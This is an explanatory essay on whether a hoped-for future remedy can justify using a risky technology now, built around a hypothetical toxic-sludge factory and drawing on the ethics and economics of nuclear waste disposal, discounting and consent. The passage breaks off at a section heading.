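# Can a hoped-for future remedy justify using a risky technology now?

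## What does it mean to rely on a remedy that does not yet exist?

People use some technologies that cause harm nobody yet knows how to prevent or undo, expecting that engineers or doctors will find a way in time. Nuclear power stations ran for decades before any country had a permanent place for their most dangerous waste. Some climate plans allow carbon dioxide to build up now and depend on removing it from the air later. People make similar bets in medicine, biotechnology and advanced AI. Deciding when such a bet is permissible is a question of ethics and public policy. Here, a remedy is a means of preventing, undoing or curing the harm a technology causes. A hoped-for remedy does not yet exist in working form but may be possible later.

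Take a factory that could open this year. It makes something people want, and it leaves a toxic sludge, which the owners will keep in a lined pit beside a river. The lining will last about thirty years. After that the sludge will reach the river and poison it for the towns downstream. Nobody can treat the sludge today, but the company's engineers expect to have a treatment before the lining fails. The case for opening the factory runs as follows:

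1. The factory brings a real benefit.
2. The harm comes later, in about thirty years.
3. A remedy will probably exist by then.
4. So it is permissible to start now.

The argument has some pull. If the treatment does arrive on time, thirty years of waiting would have cost people the factory's goods and spared nobody anything. But each step is open to attack:

- Against the real benefit: the owners and their customers may get all of it, and the towns none. May anyone place a risk on people who neither gain from it nor agree to it?
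- Against the lateness of the harm: exposure can begin at once even where illness takes decades to appear. Does a possible cure for cancer excuse exposing people to carcinogens?
- Against the word "probably": can the chance of a later remedy lower the expected harm enough? The histories of nuclear waste and of planned carbon removal bear on how far to trust such forecasts.
- Against the conclusion: a critic may grant all three premises and still want the factory to wait for a treatment that works. Can anyone test a remedy before the technology is in use?

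### What a remedy can do

The engineers' "treatment" might prevent the harm, either by changing the process so that no sludge forms or by making the sludge harmless before the lining fails. It might contain the sludge, still toxic, in a better pit away from the water. It might clean the river after a leak, or cure the people who drank from it. If the engineers promise only "a solution," the towns may not be able to tell whether it would prevent illness or only treat people who were already sick.

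Paying the towns compensates them but does not remedy the harm, because the river stays toxic however much they receive. A fund can pay for a treatment plant only once somebody knows how to build one. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1995), an intergovernmental body of mostly industrialised countries, raised this difficulty in *The Environmental and Ethical Basis of the Geological Disposal of Long-lived Radioactive Waste*. Its waste committee doubted that money invested today would compensate a society that faces, many generations later, the physical task the money was meant to fund.

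Most of the argument over nuclear waste concerns containment. High-level waste is spent reactor fuel, or the most radioactive residue of reprocessing it. The standard plan is to dispose of it permanently in a repository deep underground, where metal and rock contain it while it decays. In *Burying Uncertainty*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1993) described the choice with a riddle from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the Ring must be either hidden forever or unmade. She held that nobody had a proven way of unmaking the waste, and that hiding it involves a trade-off, since no one can isolate waste completely and also monitor it easily. Burial also makes the waste harder to retrieve if a better method turns up. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency partly answered that worry by saying that retrieval from a closed repository would be costly, though not impossible.

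Some forms of containment also leave more work for later generations than others. A surface store needs guards, cooling and repair for as long as the waste is dangerous, so each generation has to provide the remedy again. The agency's committee preferred a "passively safe" arrangement, which keeps working even if everyone forgets about it.

### How far along the remedy is

A remedy can also be nearer or further off. It helps to distinguish five stages, which for the factory look like this:

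| Stage | What the engineers have | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | An idea that breaks no known law of nature | It may never work |
| Shown in principle | A calculation or laboratory result in which the chemistry works | Cost, speed, toxic by-products |
| Shown at small scale | A pilot plant that treats a few barrels of real sludge | The full pit may behave differently |
| Shown at full scale | A plant that has cleared a whole pit somewhere | Nobody may build or fund one here |
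| In place and paid for | A working plant on the site, with staff and money to run it | Breakdown and neglect |

A remedy at any of the first four stages can be described as "possible later", so the phrase conveys little. The economist Allen Kneese was more careful than most in *The Faustian Bargain* (1973), an early critique of nuclear expansion. He wrote that the technology for drawing heat from deep hot rocks "has been only visualized", and that researchers considered a fusion demonstration reactor possible by the mid-1990s, though fusion might never be achieved. No such reactor existed by then. Both technologies were hoped-for replacements for fission power, rather than ways to deal with its waste.

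Claims about repositories have often belonged to the second stage but sounded like the fourth. Shrader-Frechette quotes Don Deere, who chaired the US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, as saying in 1990 that his board saw "no insurmountable technical reasons" why an acceptable repository could not be developed. His statement was about obstacles the experts knew of, so the search for a site could still be long and run into new ones. American planners had already run into such obstacles at Lyons, Kansas, which they had chosen for experimental storage in salt. Kneese recounts that oil companies had drilled the area full of holes, and that mining by injected water had left an unknown amount of water behind. This made Lyons unsuitable but did not rule out disposal in salt elsewhere, and the planners turned to surface stores meant to last a hundred years or so while they kept looking.

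The more stages a treatment still has to pass, the less likely it is to arrive, because the odds multiply. If it has four steps left and a four in five chance of passing each, it has only about a two in five chance of arriving. It must also arrive in time. A treatment that is almost certain to come one day may be unlikely to come within thirty years, and only the second probability matters for protecting the river. The argument for the factory needs a remedy that is available at that pit, in the quantity the pit holds, by the time the lining fails.

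The reliability of a forecast also depends on who makes it. At Maxey Flats in Kentucky, a burial site for low-level radioactive waste, officials of the operating company called the chance of waste leaving the site "essentially nonexistent". They estimated that plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch. Less than ten years after the site opened, it had travelled two miles beyond the boundary. Shrader-Frechette puts the error at six orders of magnitude, though the distances and times she gives imply something nearer nine. Workers had buried the waste in shale without canisters, so the episode is poor evidence of how a deep repository would perform, as she partly concedes. It is better evidence of how forecasters become overconfident, since the officials took knowing of no route out as grounds for thinking there was none.

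### An existing hazard and a new one

Suppose the factory opened ten years ago and there is now a pit full of sludge. Leaving the sludge there, capping it, and digging it up to move it are all unattractive options. The best choice may well be to monitor the pit closely and wait for a better treatment. But that reasoning applies only to the sludge already there and doesn't support producing more for an eleventh year.

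Public debate often conflates these two questions, and the bodies that have studied nuclear waste most closely have tried to separate them. In Canada, the organisation responsible for planning the future of spent fuel convened an ethics panel. In *Ethical and Social Framework* (Brook, Cragg and colleagues, 2005), the panel concluded that the "ethically least-bad option" would be acceptable for existing fuel if no sound one existed, because that fuel has to be dealt with somehow. New fuel required a way of managing it that is "ethically sound, not just least bad". The panel also asked whether an interim arrangement might be preferable in the hope of better technology, but left that question open.

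The British government's advisory Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) took a similar view in *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), which recommended deep disposal for about 478,000 cubic metres of waste that either existed or would come from existing activities. The committee took no position on new power stations, but warned that making more waste raised political and ethical issues "quite different" from those of already unavoidable waste. Blowers (2007), in *Some Comments on CoRWM's Position on New Build*, complained that people were nonetheless reading the committee's proposals as a solution for waste from new stations. He noted that a judge, Mr Justice Sullivan, had found the information on waste in the government's 2006 Energy Review "not merely inadequate but misleading".

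The reason for the distinction is that people can still decline to create a hazard that does not yet exist. Once it exists, nobody can choose a world without it, and a bad option can be the right one because the others are worse. Consent also differs. Wesley Cragg, a member of the Canadian panel, observed that asking a community to take a specifiable quantity of waste is different from asking it to accept indefinite quantities into an indefinite future.

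The distinction between old and new waste is less clear than it looks, however. Both bodies counted as "committed" the waste that existing reactors would produce over their remaining lives. That waste is unavoidable only if closing the reactors early is ruled out, and Kneese had proposed doing roughly that. Also, if a repository proves sound for the old waste, it may be sound for more of much the same material, and the ethical difference then shrinks to matters of size, timing and local agreement. The distinction therefore matters most when people accept the plan for the old waste only because they cannot avoid having that waste. Declining to build also has drawbacks. Kneese admitted that his strategy of phasing out fission would probably have meant more short-lived pollution from fossil fuels in the meantime.

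He also considered the argument that it was too late to worry, since the weapons programme had already left so much waste that a little more would barely matter. He replied that, on the projections he had, civilian waste would contain more radioactivity than military waste by 1980 or shortly after, and the military share would be a small percentage by 2020.

Even when the hazard already exists, people disagree about how far to rely on a future remedy. Shrader-Frechette wanted the waste kept in monitored, retrievable stores for about a century, partly to leave time for a process that might make it less harmful. This is an appeal to option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded the opposite, that a waste strategy should not assume a stable society or technological progress. Shrader-Frechette worried more that the rock would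 fail over hundreds of centuries, while the agency worried more that the institutions looking after the stores would fail over the next few. CoRWM took a position between the two. It made disposal the aim, with sturdy storage in the meantime, and left open the possibility of a better method until the repository closes, which it put at least a century away.

### Two rules

The case for the factory rests on the general rule that a project should go ahead if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, with the hoped-for remedy weighted by its chance of arriving. A treatment with a 40 per cent chance counts for something under this rule, but less than one with a 90 per cent chance. Under the opposing rule, the tested-remedy threshold, nobody may use a risky technology until someone has shown that a remedy for its main dangers works, however likely that remedy is to arrive. A mistake under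 the first rule harms the towns downstream, while a mistake under the second needlessly deprives people of the factory's goods, which can be a heavy loss if those goods are medicines or clean power.

This dispute took its present form in the nuclear debates of the 1970s. The US Atomic Energy Commission had invited comments on papers that called for a cost-benefit analysis in the environmental statement for each power reactor. Kneese, who had spent his career on such analyses, replied that the method was inadequate for this decision. He argued that it puts figures on the benefits of fission far more readily than on the hazards. He also argued that it assumes shifts of cost from one group to another do not matter much, which is hard to defend when the costs fall on people many generations away. He took his title from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had described nuclear power as a Faustian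 bargain in which society gets abundant energy in return for vigilance that can never lapse. Kneese thought Congress should decide openly whether to strike the bargain, and that society should look hard for alternatives first, with fission in reserve. He did not propose a tested-remedy threshold.

Others did want a threshold. In 1976 a British royal commission under Brian Flowers opposed any large nuclear programme until there was proof "beyond reasonable doubt" of a safe way to contain the waste. California put a similar requirement into law the same year, according to the Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), which calls for the law's repeal. The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that a federally approved "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level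 nuclear waste" exists. It exempts the units at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre by name, so it treats old hazards differently from new ones.

Refusals of this kind were fairly new. A lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values contrasted the 1970s with the 1920s, when nations would "unquestionably" have used such techniques if they had known them. Its examples of refusal were the 1971 American decision against supersonic passenger aircraft and the Austrian referendum of November 1978, which kept a finished and fuelled nuclear station from opening.

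How strict a threshold is depends on how developed the remedy must be, and the wording can change that a great deal. The Royal Society's *Developing UK policy for the management of radioactive waste* (2002) asked only that proposals for new nuclear power come with "acceptable proposals" for managing the waste. A government could meet that condition with a convincing plan. California's threshold requires the technology to exist, although "demonstrated" is also open to argument. Engineers may use the word once they can show from existing knowledge that a method will work, while people living beside the site may want to see it working.

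## Can the chance of a later remedy lower the expected harm enough?

A fair estimate of the factory's expected harm has to allow for the chance that its engineers develop a treatment for the sludge before the lining fails. Counting every illness that untreated sludge would cause overstates the harm. The philosopher Parfit made this point about escaped radiation in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. If radiation escaped next year, nobody would have an adequate defence. Over the next four centuries, people may invent a countermeasure or a medical remedy that would make the same escape much less likely to kill. A great optimist might think each death a billion times less likely, and so hardly worry about an escape in 400 years. Parfit did not claim that such optimism was plausible, but he accepted the conclusion for anyone whose optimism was, since deaths that never happen do not matter.

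The people living by the river in thirty years may also be richer than people are today and better at chemistry and medicine. A given loss of money would then hurt them less, and they could more easily afford a clean-up. If the factory opens later, some of the people who would have used its goods will die before then.

However, greater wealth makes only some losses easier to bear. In *Policymaking for posterity*, Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) observed that people usually become willing to pay more for good health and an unspoiled environment as they grow richer. In their simplest case, a generation's wellbeing is U(c) + a, where c is what it consumes and a is an amenity such as a clean river. Losing the river then lowers wellbeing by the same amount however much the generation consumes, and a rich generation would give up far more goods than a poor one to get it back.

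### What has to go right

The engineers' treatment helps the towns only if it exists, arrives in time, reaches the river or the people harmed, and works. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that someone develops it, a 0.7 chance that it is ready in time if developed, and a 0.8 chance that somebody pays for it and delivers it if it is ready in time. The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.336. If the treatment, once delivered, prevents 75 per cent of the harm, expected harm falls by 0.336 × 0.75 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent.

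Even if the engineers were certain to develop a treatment, expected harm would fall by only 42 per cent. With a perfect treatment and the original odds, it would fall by 34 per cent. We can multiply the figures because each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. For example, a government rich enough to develop the treatment may also be more likely to deliver it, and the 0.8 should already include that.

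Whether a 25 per cent cut in expected harm is enough depends on the benefit. If the factory's benefit is 170 and its harm without a remedy is 200, in any common unit, opening it with no hope of a treatment would mean a net loss of 30. A delivered treatment cuts the harm to 50. With a 33.6 per cent chance of that, the expected harm is 0.336 × 50 + 0.664 × 200 = 149.6, and the expected net benefit is 170 − 149.6 = 20.4. On expected value, the chance of a treatment makes opening the factory acceptable.

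The expected benefit only narrowly exceeds the expected harm, and going ahead is a loss again if the overall chance of a delivered treatment is below 0.2. The calculation also offsets the towns' losses with the customers' gains, which raises questions of consent and fairness that no probability can settle. Summers and Zeckhauser thought that damage people cause should weigh more heavily than damage from outside events, and saw no obvious reason for the extra weight to shrink with time. Weighting the harm 14 per cent more heavily would be enough to make opening the factory a mistake.

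Lowering the expected harm also leaves the worst case unchanged. In about two cases out of three, the towns still suffer the full 200. A remedy does limit the worst case in an example from Summers and Zeckhauser. They imagined a 1 per cent chance that climate change costs the equivalent of 90 per cent of world consumption, and a method of cooling the planet that could avert this at a cost of 20 per cent. Policymakers could then treat 20 per cent as the worst possible loss, provided, as they specified, that the method works and people can start it in time. While either condition is in doubt, the 90 per cent loss remains possible.

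If a harm were infinitely bad, only a certain remedy would lower the expected harm. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate catastrophe exposes people to potentially unlimited loss. Summers and Zeckhauser objected that people do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. They guessed that most bachelors with no dependents would give up much more than 1 per cent of their wealth, but much less than 90 per cent, to remove a 1 per cent chance of dying next week. On that view even a cataclysm is only finitely bad, so an uncertain remedy can still lower the expected harm. However, their evidence is a guess about what reasonable people would give up, and the bachelor is risking only his own life.

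### How far to trust the probabilities

The figures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have to come from someone's judgement, and people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) and connected it with undue optimism about whether a plan will succeed or a project will finish on time.

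In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half had arrived on time, although about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computing and communications were correct. Innovations rated "very likely" therefore arrived on time only roughly half the time overall, and less often outside computing. One list by two forecasters cannot establish the odds for a sludge treatment, but it is a reason to be less confident in a forecast that a remedy will "probably" arrive. The forecast dates for fusion power and the opening of nuclear waste repositories have also slipped.

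Experts can also be too pessimistic. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Jing Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier cost forecasts for several energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Both the experts and the statistical models had underestimated progress in almost all of them. Firms were already building and selling most of these technologies, which had therefore passed the stages at which a hoped-for remedy is most likely to fail. The finding supports optimism about making a working remedy cheaper, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone will find one.

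Summers and Zeckhauser described a similar split in cost forecasts. Large new public undertakings, such as the American Medicare programme or the Moon landings, have a reputation for costing far more than planners expected. Environmental rules have often cost less than predicted, and the usual examples are the American limits on sulphur emissions, the first smog controls in Los Angeles and the ban on ozone-destroying CFCs. Summers and Zeckhauser suspected that the difference comes from who supplies the estimates. Enthusiasts usually supply the figures for a new programme, while industries facing regulation have a strong incentive to exaggerate its cost to them.

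The factory's forecast comes from engineers whose employer wants to open the factory, so it is the same kind of evidence as the enthusiasts' figures. The environmental successes also followed clear commitments that required firms to cut their emissions, which gave them a reason to find cheap ways to do it. A company that is allowed to open because a remedy might be found later has less reason to look for one.

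Small errors of this kind would change the decision. If each of the three chances is 0.15 too high, the true chances are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, and the overall chance falls from 0.336 to 0.16. Going ahead is then worth about −6.

### Starting now or waiting to learn

The owners could also wait until they know whether a working treatment will be delivered in time. Waiting reduces the benefit by 20, to 150. If the treatment comes through, they open the factory and gain 150 − 50 = 100. If it does not, opening would bring a loss of 50, so they keep the factory shut and gain nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 0.336 × 100 = 33.6, compared with 20.4 from going ahead now.

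Waiting does better because the owners can turn down the bad cases once they recognise them. It stays better as long as enough of the benefit remains after the delay. If the remaining benefit is B, waiting is worth 0.336 × (B − 50), which equals 20.4 when B is about 111. Waiting would therefore still be worthwhile if the delay removed a third of the original benefit.

This result depends on several assumptions. All the harm follows once the factory opens, and closing it later prevents none. A unit of harm cancels a unit of benefit whoever receives them, and whenever. Research on the treatment goes equally well with or without a factory, and waiting tells the owners everything they need to know. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

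| Change to the example | Going ahead | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20.4 | 33.6 | Wait |
| Delay leaves only 100 of the benefit | 20.4 | 16.8 | Go ahead |
| Waiting teaches the owners nothing | 20.4 | 0.4 | Go ahead |
| Waiting shows only whether anyone can develop the treatment | 20.4 | 20.4 | Equal |
| The overall chance of a remedy is 0.7 | 75 | 70 | Go ahead |
| Without a factory, the chance of a remedy drops to 0.15 | 20.4 | 15 | Go ahead |
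| The owners can stop after a trial that brings a benefit of 20 and lasting harm of 20 | 40.3 | 33.6 | Go ahead, and stop if no remedy comes |

Almost all the value of waiting comes from what the owners learn. If they learn nothing and open later anyway, they lose 20 by waiting. Partial knowledge may not justify the wait either. If they learn only that a treatment can exist, they still have to take a chance on its timing and delivery, and with these figures waiting has no advantage. A successful laboratory test therefore justifies the wait much less than a working plant does.

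A better chance of a remedy can also make waiting less attractive. Above an overall chance of 0.6, going ahead is better than waiting, because the owners are then unlikely to learn anything that would keep the factory shut. The case for delay is strongest when the remedy is quite uncertain and research will resolve that uncertainty fairly soon. But if engineers can learn to treat the sludge only by producing some of it, an outright ban may prevent them from finding a remedy. A small trial can be a better way to learn than waiting, but only if the owners really would stop and the trial does little lasting harm, which in this example means less than about 30.

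### Irreversible choices

Economists worked out the general argument in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) began from a complaint by Allen Kneese, the critic of the nuclear bargain, that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain outcomes as certain. They considered a natural area that a developer could build on at any time but could never restore. If people may later learn how valuable the area is, preserving it for now has extra value because it leaves them free to act on what they learn. In *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry similarly showed that a planner who treats the average of each uncertain outcome as certain will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even if people don't dislike risk.

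The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, works through a simplified version. Farmers can clear a forest now, or keep it for one period and then decide. The value of clearing is known, but the forest's future value could be low, or it could be high if, for example, its plants hold useful genetic information. Keeping the forest throughout brings 320 if its value is high and 60 if it is low. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it brings 140.

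Take high and low as equally likely. A promise to keep the forest forever is then worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, since people would keep the forest in the good case (320) and clear it in the bad one (140). A planner who ignores the possibility of waiting would clear the forest today if doing so brought more than 190. One who takes it into account would ask for more than 230. In symbols, the value of waiting is

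EW = EP + E[max(D₁ − V₁, 0)],

where EP is the expected value of keeping the forest for good, D₁ is the later benefit of clearing it and V₁ is the later value of keeping it. The last term is the average gain from being able to change course, here 40.

Quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth than the better of the two immediate commitments. For the factory, waiting is worth 33.6, opening now is worth 20.4, and never opening is worth nothing, so the quasi-option value is 13.2. The OECD warns against adding this figure to a project's costs and benefits as a separate benefit. It measures how much people gain by learning more before they decide, and it is zero if waiting cannot reduce their uncertainty.

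Its size in practice is unclear. According to the OECD, a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement. Neither study gives a general figure, because the first estimate is for a particular land-use decision and the second relies on hypothetical questions put to a small sample.

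The argument also needs a clear definition of "irreversible." Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. The OECD notes that a cleared forest may grow back looking similar but with a different ecology. For the people affected, it matters whether anyone can undo the harm soon enough to help them. Relying on a hoped-for remedy means betting that a harm nobody can reverse today will become reversible in time to help them.

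Preventive measures can be irreversible too. A government that orders an expensive treatment plant and then learns that the sludge is harmless cannot get all its money back. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where the spending on emissions cuts and some of the warming may both be irreversible. When either choice could cause an irreversible loss, the advice to avoid such choices doesn't help, and decision-makers have to compare the two losses.

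### When expected progress favours earlier use

Expecting to learn more does not always justify holding back. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled people who consume a good in two periods before knowing how toxic it is. The damage falls in the second period and grows with the total amount consumed. Between the periods, scientists report on the danger, and people adjust their second-period consumption. They asked whether the prospect of a better report should make people consume less in the first period.

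Expecting better information later has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. The information will let them handle the danger more efficiently, so they are better off on average and worry less about consuming now. But they will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad. Their future consumption therefore varies more, and cautious people consume less now to prepare for that.

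Which effect is larger depends on how wellbeing changes with consumption. Economists describe this with a function v, and measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and prudence, the urge to save against a risk, by P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for small risks and for damage that is either high or low, better information reduces early use if P is greater than 2A and increases it if P is smaller. In the standard function with constant relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x at consumption level x, so better information reduces early use if γ is less than 1.

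In their simulations with γ at 0.5, a more informative report cut early consumption from 10 to 4. When they added the condition that nobody can remove the toxin once it is there, consumption fell below 2. At γ = 1 information made no difference unless that condition came into play. At γ = 2 it raised early consumption when the toxin was removable, and pushed it either way when it was not. Published estimates of γ ran from 0.1 to 100, so evidence about people's attitudes to risk could hardly settle the matter. (Gollier and colleagues use "act then learn" for taking preventive measures first, which is the reverse of opening the factory first.)

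Later work narrowed the disagreement somewhat. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concluded that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In the standard function, that unwillingness goes with a high γ, so the exception is close to the case Gollier and colleagues had identified.

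Summers and Zeckhauser model a society that cuts emissions over two periods and learns between them how damaging emissions are. If it were certain of the damage, it would make half the cuts in each period. Uncertainty can lower or raise the share made in the first period, depending on how steeply the cost of cutting rises. In one version, where each further cut costs little more than the last, the share drops to about 38 per cent. Where costs rise very steeply, it increases to 52 per cent, because a society that waits might later have to make large cuts quickly at great expense.

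These models do not change the factory result, because the factory's owners can only open or stay shut, and each unit of harm counts the same. The models do refute the general claim that anyone who expects science to advance should therefore use less of a risky technology now. But they also don't show that expected progress is by itself a reason to start. To justify starting, someone has to show that later correction will be cheap enough, or that the early benefit lost by waiting is large enough.

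### Why a discount rate is the wrong place for the remedy

Many cost-benefit analyses reduce future harms by a fixed percentage for each year until they occur. At 5 per cent a year, a harm of 200 in thirty years counts as about 46. The factory then appears to be worth 124 even if no treatment comes. Allowing for the chance of a treatment raises this only to about 135. Discounting therefore makes the remedy almost irrelevant to the decision, even though the towns have no other protection.

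Parfit argued that lateness alone is never a reason to care less about a harm. At 5 per cent, one death next year outweighs nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (He gave a figure of more than a billion, which would take about 425 years at that rate.) Several facts that often go with lateness may be good reasons, and he wanted analysts to count each directly:

- If a harm is less likely because people may find a remedy, the analyst should lower its probability. A discount rate makes it look less important even if it happens. Nor does the chance of a remedy grow by a fixed percentage each year, and some predictions are more likely to come true in the distant future than in the near one.
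- If later people will be richer, a given loss of money may matter less to them. This reason disappears if they turn out to be poorer, and a discount rate would go on shrinking the harm regardless.
- Money invested now can grow, so an early benefit may produce further benefits. That is an opportunity cost of delay, and the analyst can add it in. It has no bearing on benefits that people simply enjoy, such as a fine stretch of countryside, since nobody can reinvest the enjoyment.

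Parfit also considered compensation for children born with genetic deformities because of a policy. At 5 per cent interest, about 46 set aside today would grow to 200 in thirty years, so later victims are cheaper to compensate. That is a reason for less concern only if somebody sets the money aside and pays it. If nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused, the victims will not be paid, and the lower cost is irrelevant. Likewise, interest makes treating the sludge cheaper only for a company that has actually paid into a fund for it.

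Economists who defend discounting usually have a more careful version in mind. The standard formula is ρ = δ + ηg, where ρ is the discount rate, δ is pure impatience, or a preference for earlier people, and g is the growth of consumption. The term η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With Weitzman's values of 2 per cent for δ, 2 per cent for g and 2 for η, the rate is 6 per cent, and a dollar in a century is worth about a third of a cent today. The formula counts growing wealth separately, as Parfit wanted, but it has no term for the chance that someone will find a treatment for a particular toxin. An analyst who adds a little to δ for that chance, and also lowers the expected harm to reflect it, has counted the remedy twice.

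Summers and Zeckhauser devised a case that tests pure impatience by ruling out any later remedy. One comet has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the Earth in 100 years, and another has a 1 in 10 chance in 400 years. Either would end all sentient life, and people today have one missile. Most would probably aim it at the second comet. Even a 1 per cent discount rate favours aiming at the first, because 300 more years shrink a loss about twentyfold, which outweighs the tenfold greater risk. If people might have better missiles in 400 years, aiming at the first comet could be sensible, but the reason would be the lower chance of the second collision rather than its distance in time, as in Parfit's radiation case.

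The most developed philosophical defence of a positive δ appeals to family ties. People may care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps more about grandchildren than about remote descendants. Parfit replied that such concern should level off after enough generations, and that it does not justify inflicting grave harm. A government that expected fallout from a nuclear test to kill people could not justify the test by moving it to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners died instead of its own citizens. Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, answered that special relationships affect the morality of harming people, and that in decisions such as climate policy, present humanity as a whole is permitted to favour its nearer descendants. His argument seriously challenges the view that δ must be zero. It does little to support the factory's case, since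 many of the people who will drink from the river in thirty years are alive today, and the rest will include their children.

### What successors could do and what they will do

Even if the towns' future government could easily afford the treatment and install it, it might not do so, and the figure of 0.8 for delivery depends on how likely the owners think it is to act. If they count delivery as certain because it is possible, the overall chance of a remedy rises to 0.42 and opening is worth 33. If they think the government has only a 0.3 chance of acting, the overall chance falls to 0.126 and opening is worth about −11.

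The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a case of this kind in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), asking whether Professor Procrastinate should accept an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to write the review, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write it, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate review.

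Philosophers called possibilists say the reviewer should accept, since accepting is part of the best course open to him. Jackson and Pargetter defended the rival view, actualism, which says he should judge accepting by what would actually follow. Since he would not write the review, he should decline. One objection is that this lets him escape a duty because of his own laziness. They answered that he also ought to accept and write the review, which he could do, and that he can be criticized for not doing so. But they denied that he ought to accept when he will not write it.

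The case for counting what people will do, rather than what they could do, is even stronger when someone else has to act later. The professor could at least resolve to change his habits. The owners cannot make resolutions for a government thirty years away, and that government's decisions will determine what remains in the river the towns drink from. A lender who knows that a borrower could repay but won't has no reason to treat the loan as safe. Parfit's point about compensation fits this view, since a payment that people could make but won't does not reduce the victims' loss.

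Predicting what later generations will do is hard, partly because present choices influence them. Summers and Zeckhauser pointed out that if people today make a large effort for the distant future, the next generation may do less in response. If each generation expects this, all may do little. They also described how one generation's effort can encourage the next to make its own. For example, a family may keep its grandparents' antique furniture, although selling it would raise useful money, because nobody wants to be the one who ends the tradition. Clear, simple precedents are more likely to encourage later effort than complicated schedules that the present generation already fails to meet.

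Opening the factory in the hope of a later remedy sets a poor precedent. The owners would be asking a later government to pay for a treatment they had put off paying for themselves, and that government could use the same argument to pass the problem on again. The owners can make delivery of the treatment more likely by paying into a protected fund before any sludge leaves the plant, and by signing a contract that obliges someone to build the treatment works once engineers know how. Money and a contract already in place are evidence of what people will do, so they would justify a higher estimate of the chance of delivery than the fact that a future government could afford to act. They don't make the invention itself any more certain.

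## May the risk be placed on people who neither gain from it nor agree to it?

Even with a protected fund and a signed contract, the towns downstream would carry a risk that other people chose for them. In the earlier calculation, opening the factory was the better option because the customers' gains outweighed the towns' expected losses. A woman living by the river could accept every figure and still object that the customers' gains do nothing for her and that nobody asked for her consent.

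Expected-value reasoning does not consider whether the people who bear a risk gain from it or agree to it. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that this reasoning treats people only as bearers of gains and losses, so a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. It also makes no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on someone else. The technical definition of "risk" likewise ignores who gets hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), analysts usually use the word to mean the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, a usage that entered risk analysis with a 1975 American study of reactor safety. Moral philosophers were slow to object because they had mostly judged actions whose outcomes were known and left uncertainty to decision theorists.

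### A parcel on a crowded bus

The philosophers Richard and Val Routley turned the objection into a story in a 1978 article on nuclear energy. A crowded bus is making a very long journey, with passengers getting on and off along the way. Early in the trip, someone sends a parcel of highly toxic, explosive gas to a distant stop. He knows that the thin container will probably fail before it arrives, and that a pothole, a breakdown in the heat or a thief could make it fail sooner. If the gas escapes, it will probably kill many passengers and leave others seriously ill.

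The consignor has plenty of excuses:

- The gas may never escape.
- The bus may crash first, or the passengers may change to another bus and leave the parcel behind.
- The driver and passengers are responsible for keeping the journey smooth.
- After such a long trip, the passengers may no longer care what happens to them.
- His firm makes the gas as a by-product and cannot afford a better container. If the firm fails, his family, his workers and the local village will all suffer.

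The Routleys treated the last excuse as his main argument, and rejected it with the others. They thought nuclear waste raised the same moral problem, and concluded that nuclear power is unacceptable if people apply the same standards of behaviour to the future as to the present. They were not persuaded by the replies that doing without it would keep people poor or make the lights go out.

The consignor's excuses for sending the gas do not include a hoped-for remedy. The closest is "The gas may never escape", which also relies on luck, but it concerns whether the gas leaks, not whether anyone could deal with a leak. Suppose the consignor adds that one passenger is a chemist who may well find an antidote before the container gives way. If he has good grounds for saying so, the danger is smaller than it looked. The passengers could still ask why he did not wait for the antidote before sending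 the parcel, and the chemist could object that she never agreed to look for one. Similarly, anyone who relies on later people to find a remedy leaves them with that work as well as the danger.

The story makes the consignor easy to condemn because his passengers gain nothing from the parcel. But people born long after a nuclear station closes may inherit some of the wealth and knowledge that its electricity helped to produce. How much they inherit is hard to establish, but nobody should assume it is nothing.

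### Shue's revolver

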